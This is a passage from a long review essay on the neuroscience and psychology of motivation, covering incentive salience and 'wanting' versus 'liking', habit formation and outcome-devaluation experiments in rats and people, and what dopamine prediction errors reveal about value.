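It is also unclear how much the salt result depends on dopamine. The lever activated dopamine-related brain regions in the salt-hungry rats. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a major target of dopamine neurons, had no effect on salt appetite. That experiment tested the appetite for salt itself, so dopamine could still affect how strongly a cue for salt attracts an animal.

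### Putting the body into the formula

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, added a term for bodily state to the temporal-difference account of value. In their model, the "wanting" that a cue triggers is

the immediate reward, adjusted by κ + γV(next)

where V(next) is the learned value of what comes afterwards and κ (kappa) is a positive number that represents the body's present state. When the body is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and "wanting" equals the learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1, and being full lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt mainly affects cues for salt.

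The adjustment changes the learned reward r to either κ × r or r + log κ. Suppose that nothing of value follows the salt, so V(next) is 0, and that the rats have learned a value of −1.3 for the salt, the figure Zhang and colleagues use for an unpleasant taste. Suppose also that the new salt hunger raises κ to 5.

- Multiplying gives 5 × −1.3 = −6.5, which would make the lever more repulsive than ever.
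- Adding gives −1.3 + log 5 = −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31 (using natural logarithms), so the lever becomes mildly attractive.

With the additive form, the lever becomes attractive once κ passes about 3.7, even though the learned value stays at −1.3. If the rat gets enough salt and κ returns to 1, the lever should become repulsive again without any new learning.

Multiplying by a negative κ would also make the lever attractive, but it would reverse the order of a group of tastes, so the strongest and nastiest of three salt solutions would become the best. Adding the same amount to all three keeps them in order. Zhang and colleagues therefore use addition when a cue switches between bad and good, and multiplication when it only becomes more or less attractive.

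They tested the model by recording from the ventral pallidum, a brain region that relays reward signals. Rats learned that one tone meant intense salt, another meant sugar and a third meant nothing. At first, only the sugar tone produced much firing. After the rats became salt-hungry, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone, even before they had tasted salt again. The responses to the other two tones didn't increase.

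In a second test, rats received two cues in a row before sugar. No reward immediately follows the first cue, so κ does not affect that cue's "wanting", which stays at the learned value, γr. The second cue comes just before the sugar, so its "wanting" is κr. Amphetamine, which stimulates dopamine release, should therefore mainly strengthen the response to the second cue. The recordings showed this pattern, both after a single dose and in rats whose earlier binges had made their dopamine systems more reactive.

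These results are hard to explain with a value that changes only through experience. But the model describes the change in the rats better than it explains it, because it doesn't specify how a body that has never lacked salt sets the right κ. Having two forms to choose from also makes the model easier to fit to any result.

### Looking for the same pull in people

Experimenters often study how people respond to cues by measuring where they look. In a computer version of the lever procedure that Heck and colleagues describe, an image at the top of the screen predicts a coin that will appear elsewhere. Some people look longer at the image, like sign-trackers, and others at the place where the coin will be. In another task, people search a display for a target and respond more slowly when it contains a distracting item that signals a high reward, even though the distraction doesn't help them.

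But looking is a much weaker sign of attraction than jumping on a lever. People might look at a reward cue because it's informative, particularly if its outcome is uncertain. The link with drug use is more suggestive. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which heroin users whose attention was more strongly drawn to heroin cues were more likely to relapse within three months. Craving also depends on context. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette for most of a long flight, but begin to want one as landing approaches.

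Transfer experiments come closer to measuring choice. An injection of amphetamine into a rat's nucleus accumbens keeps dopamine high for an hour, but according to Berridge, the rat's effort surges when a reward cue comes on and fades within about a minute of the cue ending. In the 2016 human study mentioned earlier, which was a test of the same kind, food cues stopped having an effect once the food had become unpleasant. This result is compatible with Zhang's model, because disgust could lower κ, but it isn't evidence that people are drawn to food they no longer like.

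Some evidence suggests that people can be drawn to things without realising it. In one experiment Berridge describes, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces flashed too briefly to notice. The happy faces led them to pour and drink more of a fruit drink, and to offer more money for it, while the angry faces had the opposite effect. Their motivation changed without any change in how they rated their mood, though the happy faces may also have made the drink taste better to them.

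In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge take this as "wanting" with neither conscious desire nor conscious pleasure. The cocaine could also have simply reinforced pressing, since the experiment didn't test whether any cue had become attractive.

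The most convincing human evidence comes from a side effect of treating Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons. Untreated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. But some newer treatments stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and some patients taking them begin to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex compulsively. Berridge puts the share with an addiction-like syndrome at 15% or more. Robinson and Berridge say that up to 45% may have strong new urges, which only sometimes lead to a behavioural addiction.

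These urges typically decline when doctors reduce or stop the medication, which is good evidence that the drugs cause them. Some patients also take far more of their medication than prescribed, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. In one brain-imaging study, the more dopamine L-DOPA released in such patients, the more they said they compulsively wanted the drug, but dopamine release didn't correlate with how much they liked it. Someone watching one of these patients at a casino would think the patient seemed to value gambling very highly, and might have no way of knowing that medication had caused the urge.

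### Thirty years of a theory of addiction

Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed the *incentive-sensitization theory* of addiction in 1993. It starts from the observation that repeated, intermittent drug use can make the dopamine system of a vulnerable person react more strongly to drugs and their cues. This change, called sensitization, can last for years. If dopamine produces "wanting" and not "liking", drug cues will trigger stronger and stronger urges while the pleasure of the drug stays the same or fades. The theory would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, sometimes when they no longer expect to enjoy the drug much.

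Robinson and Berridge conclude that three decades of evidence have supported the theory. They apply it only to the minority of drug users whose urges become so strong that the two researchers consider them compulsive. By their figures, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who use drugs heavily in their twenties later stop on their own. In their account, someone can resist a compulsive urge many times but may still give in eventually if it returns often enough.

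George Koob and colleagues think that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because cocaine withdrawal is often mild and brief, and people also relapse when they aren't distressed. Other researchers describe addiction as a habit. Robinson and Berridge reply that addicted people often have to find money, a dealer and a way to buy, under conditions that change every day, which takes more flexibility than a habit allows.

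Another critic pointed out that people with addictions often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree, and accept some blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure falling. The theory only requires "wanting" to grow faster than "liking". In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable. So even in addiction, people probably rarely "want" a drug without "liking" it at all, and more often want it far more than the pleasure would justify.

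Opioid addiction is harder for the incentive-sensitization theory to explain. Critics cite brain scans in which heroin gave addicted people a high without any detectable release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, answer that the people in those scans were on methadone, a substitute opioid, and had taken their last dose only a day earlier. Recent use can temporarily hide sensitization. They add that this type of scan is insensitive. In another study, morphine changed the signal by only 8–9%, which may reflect a fivefold rise in dopamine. They admit that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory.

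These replies are reasonable, and animal experiments support the claim about recent use. But the replies also make the theory difficult to refute. A strong dopamine response in a scan supports sensitization, but a weak one may only mean that the test came too soon after drug use or took place in a laboratory that didn't feel like a place to take drugs. A fairer test would scan people several weeks after they had stopped taking drugs, with familiar drug cues present, and count a weak response against the theory.

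Robinson and Berridge now think some people become sensitized without drugs, through gambling, food or sex. The evidence is that people with these addictions show unusually strong brain responses to the relevant cues. These responses could as easily result from the addiction as cause it, and we can learn little from them about people with ordinary attachments to their phones or savings.

### Is pleasure itself a proxy?

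Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, treats "liking" as an early guess at how good a food will be for the animal in the long run. This section has so far treated "liking" as the standard that "wanting" can depart from. The long-run value, he argues, depends on how well the food nourishes the animal, but signals from the gut arrive so late that the animal can't easily tell which of its actions deserves the credit. A sweet taste lets the animal guess immediately, and it can cancel the guess later if digestion proves it wrong.

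Dayan borrows the mathematics from *potential-based shaping*, a method that computer scientists use to speed up learning without changing what an agent ends up valuing. It adds a term to the prediction error:

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Here φ (phi) is the early guess, and this version leaves out discounting. When the animal tastes something sweet, φ goes up and the error is positive, so the animal learns at once that getting the food was a good idea. When digestion ends, φ goes back down by the same amount, which cancels what the taste added and leaves only the nourishment, r. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan.

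Dayan simulated three flavours: one that is very sweet but has no nutritional value (φ = 2, r = 0), one that is nourishing but not sweet (φ = 0, r = 2), and one whose sweetness and nutritional value match (φ = 1, r = 1). The table shows a shortened version of the simulation, with a single step between taste and digestion and his learning rate of 0.4. Each figure is the value the animal has learned to expect from that flavour.

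| Number of tastes | Sweet but empty | Nourishing but not sweet | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.05 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.91 | 0.99 |

The empty flavour has the highest value of the three at first, but it's almost worthless by the tenth taste. The nourishing one starts with no value and ends up far ahead. In the matched case, learning is quick and there's nothing to correct.

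As far as Dayan knows, nobody has run this experiment with animals. In related experiments, an animal licks one liquid while a tube puts another into its stomach. The results suggest that what reaches the stomach has a large influence on what animals go on to consume. But Berridge cites older studies in which rats worked little or not at all for food delivered straight to the stomach. Dayan's model can explain some of this, since learning is slow without a taste to help it. The model has more trouble explaining diet drinks. If the reward from "liking" were always offset later, people should lose interest in these drinks after having enough of them, and many don't, though caffeine may be part of the reason.

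Dayan also discusses a more radical version, in which nothing in the outside world is a reward in itself. Evolution would have given animals a built-in estimate of something like how long they can expect to live, and changes in that estimate would take the place of reward. Nourishment would then also be a proxy, though a more reliable one than sweetness. Tracing the saver's love of money back to the pleasures it once bought would therefore lead only to other proxies.

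Dayan's proposal is about what "liking" does for learning. Even if it is correct, it wouldn't imply that pleasure is worthless, or that people should care about their expected lifespan instead. A person who enjoys a piece of music can accept the proposal and still think the enjoyment is worth having.

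## Habits and how far they govern human behaviour

People sometimes keep doing something they neither enjoy nor feel drawn to, because they have done it many times in the same place. The context triggers such a habit regardless of the outcome's current value. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, give the example of a driver on the way to a doctor's appointment who turns left at a familiar crossroads because that is the way to work. The driver neither wants to go to work nor finds the turn attractive. If most behaviour were like this, watching people would reveal little about what they value. Psychologists can produce habits in rats under some conditions but have had much more trouble doing so in people.

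### Overtrained rats

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the outcome devaluation test in the early 1980s. *Investigating habits* describes one of Adams's experiments, in which rats learned to press a lever for food and stopped training soon afterwards. Once lithium chloride had put them off the food, they pressed the lever less. In experiments of this kind, rats that have trained for much longer keep pressing.

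*Hierarchical Action Control* sets out the usual explanation, in which a rat learns that pressing a lever leads to food and also forms a direct link between the lever and the act of pressing. Practice strengthens this link until it outweighs what the rat knows about the food.

Whether a habit forms depends on more than the amount of practice. Rats form habits sooner when food becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on how many times they press a lever. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which rats trained with a choice of actions remained goal-directed even after a lot of practice.

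Some newer studies didn't find the classic pattern. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested groups of 10 or 11 rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training. Only the 8-day group pressed less after eating its fill of the food. If insensitivity to devaluation always meant habit, rats would have a habit, lose it and then regain it, which doesn't fit the idea that habits only strengthen with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol still pressed less if they had just had some, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats became insensitive to devaluation within a few sessions when the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial,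 which may have acted as a strong signal to press.

An animal can also be habitual in one respect and not in another. According to *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, mice trained for a long time kept pressing a lever after their reward had lost its value, but licked and checked for the reward less. Someone who counted only the lever presses would conclude that the mice still wanted the reward.

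### One day of training against three

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the same pattern in people as in rats in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (2009). Hungry volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons for M&Ms and corn chips, which they ate afterwards. An abstract image showed which snack was on offer. Each second, a reward had a one in ten chance of becoming available, and the next press collected it. Sixteen people did this for two eight-minute sessions in one day, and fifteen others did twelve sessions over three days.

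Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant, went back into the scanner, and pressed for three minutes without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while the three-day group pressed about equally for both. As the three-day group's training went on, the images also produced a stronger response in a part of the putamen that corresponds to a region rats need for habits.

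This was the only experiment that had shown such an effect of practice in people when de Wit and colleagues published five attempts of their own. The first three used different tasks, and the last two repeated the snack experiment outside a scanner.

| Task | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
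| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press for M&Ms or corn chips | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Press for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

The experimenters devalued the shock by disconnecting the electrode on one wrist. People's responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the wrist that was still at risk. They devalued some of the coins by announcing a stock market crash that made those coins subtract points. In all five experiments people responded less for whatever had lost its value, and extra training did not reliably change the size of that drop in any of them. In the two snack experiments, the data were nearly four times as likely if training made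 no difference as if it did.

De Wit and colleagues had calculated that 16 people would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the original one. They also found that their procedure differed slightly, because they reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more of a snack, whereas Tricomi and colleagues had said so only on the first day. The original three-day group had therefore heard this two days before the test, and the one-day group had heard it the same day. Some of the apparent habit may have been due to people forgetting the instruction.

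*Determining the effects of training duration* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test so far. Four laboratories ran the snack experiment with over 300 people, following a preregistered plan, and all three original researchers took part. The length of training had no significant effect in any of the five samples. When Pool and colleagues combined their results with the earlier ones, including the original, devaluation reduced pressing by 0.54 standard deviations after one day of training and 0.41 after three. That difference is in the expected direction but could easily be chance.

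Researchers have also tried longer training and different tests. The preprint *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* reports five pilot experiments in which a total of 177 people practised a button-pressing game on their phones. Those who trained for longer did better on tests that added a second task, which suggests that the game had become more automatic, but they weren't clearly less sensitive to devaluation. In the three experiments reported in *The Degraded Contingency Test Fails to Detect Habit Induction in Humans*, people practised one response four times as often as another over three days. The experimenters then changed the rules so that responding prevented the reward, and people were no more likely to persist with the response they had practised more.

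Although other attempts to induce habits experimentally have failed, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports success with a redesigned task. Still, if a few days of practice commonly made people indifferent to what they were working for, the larger studies should have detected it.

### What a failed devaluation test means

Participants in Pool and colleagues' study differed widely, which the averages don't show. The team grouped people by how much their pressing changed after they ate their fill. For 212 of the 306, it barely changed, and these people made up about the same share of both training groups. Pool and colleagues suggest that the task may create habits so quickly that most people have one by the end of the first day, and that further training therefore adds little.

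Pool and colleagues also found a possible explanation for the conflicting results when they looked at the 199 people who had completed questionnaires on stress, anxiety and impulsivity. Extra training did make people with little anxiety, worry and isolation less sensitive to devaluation, as in the classic rat studies, but people with high levels of these were already insensitive after a day. Since people who volunteer for scanner studies tend to be less anxious, the participants in the original experiment may have happened to be people in whom training matters. Pool and colleagues present this finding as exploratory, and it has not held up well, since a later study by Rani Gera and colleagues used a scanner and still found no effect of training.

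Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, didn't find the stress effect either, although their measure of stress combined somewhat different questions. They suspect that many of the people who kept pressing still wanted the snack. Some may have been full of corn chips but happy to earn more for later, and some may have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed. Others may have pressed because they were bored.

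To rule this out, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, and later told people that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the others changed it a little. The share who clearly changed was larger in the group with more training (40 of 52) than in the group with less (31 of 55).

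In a reanalysis of the earlier data, people whose liking for the snack had fallen less also tended to change their pressing less. The correlations were only 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera's, so remaining liking for the snack probably explains only part of the continued pressing, unless the ratings were very poor measures of what people wanted. Telling people that gold now costs them money may also prompt them to stop and think, and so hide a habit that would have shown if they had instead eaten until they were full.

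Research on cues suggests that the strength of the devaluation matters. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue for a reward prompts people to work for it. Weak devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill, didn't stop cues from having this effect, but strong devaluation largely did. This would explain why food cues stopped motivating people in the 2016 study described earlier, which made the food unpleasant.

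Someone who keeps working for a reward that has lost all its value doesn't necessarily have a strong habit. She may be bad at keeping track of what her actions lead to, or at acting on what she knows. Testing whether people keep working for such a reward measures only the balance between habit and goal-directed control, not the strength of each.

De Wit and colleagues think the devaluation test mostly measures goal-directed control. They point to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often respond for devalued outcomes. In one study, the patients who did this most knew least about which response led to which outcome, while their knowledge of which response went with which signal made no difference. In two other studies, people who relied more on a model of the task adjusted better to devaluation, but reliance on cached values didn't predict how well they adjusted. Brain scans provide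 some evidence that habits do contribute to responding for devalued outcomes in Tourette syndrome and alcohol dependence.

### When people have no time to think

People may form habits in the laboratory but override them. Oh and Collins cite an experiment in which, over several days of training, people became slower to respond correctly to devalued signals, as if they had to hold back a growing urge to press.

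In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues tried to expose such urges by making people respond very fast. People practised pressing a particular key for each signal, and then some of the pairings changed. The study compared 4,000 practice trials over four days with about 40, according to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*. People pressed the old key by mistake more often after the longer practice, but mainly when they had less than 600 milliseconds to respond.

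Oh and Collins produced a similar effect in under an hour, without forcing anyone to hurry. Students learned which keys collected rewards in the arms of a small maze. After 200 trials for one group and 600 for the other, the colour of their character changed and the keys for two of the arms swapped. The colours then alternated at random, and the students had three seconds in each arm to press as many correct keys as they could. Between half a second and one second into that time, the group with more practice was more biased towards the keys they had learned first. By the last half second, the two groups were about equally biased.

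This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Oh and Collins excluded about half the students for inattention, failure to learn or poor strategies, leaving groups of 37 and 36. The extra practice also reduced mistakes under the original colour more clearly than it increased mistakes under the new one, so part of the effect may just be that people knew the original keys better.

These experiments also differ from devaluation experiments, because someone who presses an old key still wants the reward but makes an error about how to get it. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared the two kinds of task. When people had more time to prepare, they made fewer habitual responses in the task with changed keys but more in the devaluation task, though this comparison didn't correct for how often people responded overall. So there is good evidence that practice can produce a slip lasting a fraction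 of a second, but this doesn't show that practice can keep someone working for an outcome she no longer wants.

### Habits outside the laboratory

Three days may be too short for a habit to form. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues (2010), in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254 days. According to *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems*, habit strength in that study rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

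But Lally and colleagues measured habit strength with a questionnaire about things like how automatic the action felt. An action can feel automatic and still depend on its outcome. Most people brush their teeth without thinking about it, and they also want clean teeth. The 66 days therefore estimate how long an action takes to become effortless, and are little evidence of whether people would carry on once they had no reason to.

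A field experiment with popcorn, also cited by de Wit and colleagues, comes closer to a devaluation test. People who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn than other people did in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. If they had just been less fussy about popcorn, they should have eaten more in both places, so the cinema seems to have prompted them to eat.

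Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that a familiar context brings a response directly to mind, without any goal, even an unconscious one. They suggest that researchers should study how habits and goals interact, because they don't think behaviour is wholly habitual or wholly goal-directed. For example, someone might go to the cinema to see a film and then eat popcorn out of habit.

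It is hard to say how often people act out of habit regardless of the outcome, because measures of habit don't agree. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues gave people six laboratory tasks meant to measure habits, along with questionnaires about their everyday habits. They found no evidence that the approaches measured the same thing, and no association between the tasks and the habits people reported. Estimates that much of daily life is habitual may be right if "habitual" means frequent and automatic, but there is no comparable evidence for how much of it people would do regardless of the outcome.

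### Repetition without reward

Researchers also disagree about what underlies a habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes an account in which habits depend on cached values, which would explain why they persist after their outcomes are devalued.

*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, proposes an alternative in which habits involve no value. Each time a person does something in a situation, she becomes more likely to do it there again, whatever her reason for doing it and whether or not it turns out well. If she deliberately makes the same choice often enough, she will eventually make it out of habit.

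A simple version of this idea looks much like the error-correction rule for cached values:

H(new) = H(old) + η × (A − H(old))

H is the strength of the habit. A is 1 if the person performs the action in that situation and 0 if she does something else. The rule no longer includes the reward, R. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.2 for both rules, and someone presses a button six times but gets a reward worth 10 only for the first three presses.

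| Press | Reward | Cached value afterwards | Habit strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.88 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0 | 3.90 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.12 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.74 |

As long as every press earns the reward, the cached value of pressing and the strength of the habit rise together, so it's impossible to tell which one causes the pressing. When the rewards stop, the cached value falls but the habit keeps getting stronger. The habit weakens only if the person does something else in the same situation.

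Goal-directed control can change a habit by repeatedly choosing a different action. Miller and colleagues simulated an agent with two actions, one rewarded half the time and the other never. After 1,000 trials, they switched the rewards. The goal-directed part of the agent soon learned which action was now better, but the habit continued to favour the old one until the agent had been choosing the new one consistently for some time.

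An ordinary devaluation test can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that a habit will survive it. Nebe and colleagues therefore designed one task in which they varied how often people chose an option separately from how much it paid, and another in which they told people what to choose and gave no rewards. They found that options people had chosen more often during training had a stronger influence on them later, and concluded that habits may not need external rewards. In the unrewarded task, people could have guessed that the experimenters expected them to stick with the familiar option. Nebe and colleagues tried to allow for this by measuring each person's tendency to give socially desirable answers.

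Other recent studies had similar results. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) fitted models to people's choices and found that their habits depended only on how often they had repeated a sequence of actions. In *The Law of Recency*, people also acquired habits without rewards, but the paper's explanation is that seeing something reminds people of what they did the last time they saw it. If so, what someone did most recently may matter more than how many times they have done it.

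The cached-value account is still viable. Oh and Collins reproduced the slips in their maze task with a model that had only learned values, by letting values from the original colour influence choices under the new one. Practice had a weaker effect in the model than in the participants, but the result shows that slips under time pressure don't require a value-free habit. People could also have both value-based and value-free habits.

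### Is a habit a valuation?

A habit based on a cached value contains an estimate of how good an action is. The estimate was learned from past rewards and may be out of date, but a bad enough experience will correct it. A value-free habit can be inconvenient, but it can't contain a wrong estimate of what an action is worth because it contains no estimate at all.

Such a habit may still tell us something about a person's values, because people often begin doing things for a reason. If the saver makes her monthly transfer out of habit, this is a sign that she once wanted to save, but no evidence that she still does. Repetition might also create a new preference. Nebe and colleagues cite studies which suggest that choosing something can make people value it more, even if they never see the outcome. After forty years of transfers, the saver may care about saving partly because she has done it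 so often.

Habit explains some of her behaviour better than the rest. She probably makes the transfer on about the same day each month, in the same way, and could easily do it without thinking. But each trip she turns down is a separate decision, which she makes because of what the trip would do to her balance. That looks like goal-directed action, with the balance as the goal.

The experiments also give some reason to doubt that habit alone would keep the saver saving if she stopped wanting the money. Most people in the study with gold and diamonds responded less for the devalued picture almost as soon as they learned that it would cost them money. But they had been told in capital letters that its value had changed, and nobody is likely to tell the saver that she now has enough.

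## What dopamine signals and whether it marks what people value

Whether dopamine release shows what someone really values, as people often imply, depends on what dopamine neurons respond to. If it did, a value learner could record the saver's dopamine while she reads her bank statement, and wouldn't have to work out from her behaviour whether habit, attraction or a considered wish keeps her saving. The account of what these neurons respond to that has dominated since the 1990s now has several serious rivals.

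### A burst that moves from the reward to its cue

In 1997 the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed an explanation for a puzzling pattern in recordings from monkeys. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when a monkey unexpectedly got juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead of the juice. If the juice then didn't come, the neurons briefly stopped firing when it was due.

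The temporal-difference prediction error, which is the reward plus the change in value, behaves the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 10, the monkey can't tell when the cue will appear, and there is no discounting.

| Event | Reward | Value after | Value before | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before learning | 10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Cue, after learning | 0 | 10 | 0 | +10 |
| Expected juice arrives | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
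| Expected juice fails to come | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The match is more impressive because computer scientists had developed the rule for their own purposes. Starkweather and Uchida call the match exceptional in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*.

Even if this account is entirely correct, the table is bad news for anyone who hopes to read values from dopamine. The monkey wants the expected juice as much as ever, yet the error is 0 because the juice is no surprise. A wage that arrives on the usual day should likewise produce little or no burst, while an unexpected refund of a few pounds should produce one. The first two rows also have the same error, although the first event is a reward and the second is only a sign of one. To recover the reward from the error, an observer would have to rearrange the formula:

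r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

So the observer needs to know what the animal expected before and after the event. Without both numbers, a dopamine burst of 10 could mean that the saver finds money rewarding in itself or that she has just learned she can afford something else.

### Making a proxy with a laser

Recordings can't show whether the bursts cause a cue to become attractive. To test this, researchers use *optogenetics*, in which they make chosen neurons sensitive to light and activate them with a laser. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual view, that the burst transfers the reward's value to the cue. On this view, an artificial burst should be able to create a learned proxy without any reward.

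In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) paired a cue with activation of dopamine neurons in rats. The cue was a light and tone lasting seven seconds, and a laser activated the neurons for the last five. Each session had 25 pairings, and the rats never received food. The laser targeted the ventral tegmental area in eight rats and the substantia nigra, a neighbouring group of dopamine cells, in another eight. Both groups soon began to move when the cue came on, mostly before the laser did. Rats that got the cue and the laser at separate times did not start moving in response to the cue.

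But the two groups moved differently. Rats with stimulation in the ventral tegmental area went up to the cue light, while the others ran about vigorously, often in circles, and almost never approached it. Saunders and colleagues then gave the rats the new-action test, in which pressing a lever turned on the cue light but not the laser. Only the rats with stimulation in the ventral tegmental area pressed it, so for them the cue had passed two of the three tests for incentive salience described earlier.

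In a further experiment, the laser activated only the neurons that project to one region, which differed between groups. The animals came to work for the cue when those neurons projected to the core of the nucleus accumbens, but not when they projected to its shell or to the dorsal striatum. All the groups worked about equally hard for the laser itself. So an animal may work for something without coming to work for its cue, and where the neurons release dopamine may matter more than how much they release.

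The experiment is the clearest evidence that dopamine can create a learned proxy, but it doesn't show that the rats wanted the cue for its own sake. The laser worked as a reward, and no one devalued it, so the rats could have wanted the cue because it predicted more stimulation. The cue's effect also faded quickly in a related group of rats, where the movement it triggered fell to its first-day level after a single session without the laser. By contrast, the rats that worked for darkness kept doing so for days.

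Artificial stimulation can motivate animals strongly. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, some mice kept pressing a lever for it even when each press also shocked their feet. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys chose between two cues that predicted the same juice. One cue also predicted stimulation, and the monkeys chose that cue more often. An observer who took these choices at face value would conclude that the monkeys preferred one of two identical drinks.

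### Learning that leaves the cue worthless

Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, also activated neurons in the ventral tegmental area, but got a very different result. In one experiment, 28 rats heard sound A followed by sound B 12 times. In half the rats, a laser activated dopamine neurons for one second as B began. All the rats then learned that B led to sugar pellets.

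If a burst gives value to whatever comes just before it, the stimulated rats should have worked to hear A. But they pressed a lever for A no more than for a control sound, and no more than the unstimulated rats did. Both groups pressed for B, so the test was working.

The stimulation did affect what the rats learned. Unstimulated rats went to the food port when they heard A, because they could infer that B and then food might follow. Stimulated rats did this less. The bursts seem to have had the same effect as extra training, since rats also do this less after 48 pairings of A and B than after 12, apparently because they come to treat "B after A" as a different event from B alone.

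Sharpe and colleagues found much the same in two other experiments. In one, with 16 rats, stimulation let the rats learn a link between two sounds that they would otherwise have missed, because another cue already predicted the second sound. They went to the food port more when they heard the first sound, but wouldn't press a lever to hear it. In the other, with 12 rats, stimulation followed a light 280 times and helped the rats learn a complicated rule about when food would come, but it didn't make them press more for the light.

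Several differences between the two studies could explain why only the rats of Saunders and colleagues worked for the cue. The number of pairings is probably not the main one, since 280 is a lot. Saunders and colleagues used five-second bursts in the rats that took the lever test, while Sharpe and colleagues used one-second bursts, which are closer to natural ones. When Saunders and colleagues tried one-second bursts, the rats still learned to move when the cue appeared, but this is weaker evidence that the cue attracted them than pressing a lever for it would be.

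The timing of the laser also differed. Saunders and colleagues used it while the cue was still on and nothing else was happening, whereas in the other study the burst came just as a second event began, so the rats could connect the first cue with that event. Sharpe and colleagues see the two sets of results as complementary. They suggest that a brief burst tied to an outside event strengthens the link between events, and that long or poorly timed dopamine release, like that caused by addictive drugs, may give excessive value to whatever is around.

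This seems plausible, although the groups in the second study were small, and finding no extra pressing in six or eight rats isn't strong evidence that there was none. Varying the length of the burst and the presence of a second event separately, then giving every rat the lever test, would show which of them matters.

### Surprise at things that don't matter

Natural dopamine release also responds to events that have no value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured it with a fluorescent sensor while 14 rats were exposed to pairs of neutral cues. At first every cue released dopamine. The response faded with repetition, and faded faster for the second cue in each pair, which the first cue predicted. When the researchers reversed the order for another five rats, the response to the cues that had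 previously come second returned at once. No cue had yet led to food, so the release can't have reflected how rewarding the rats expected the cues to be.

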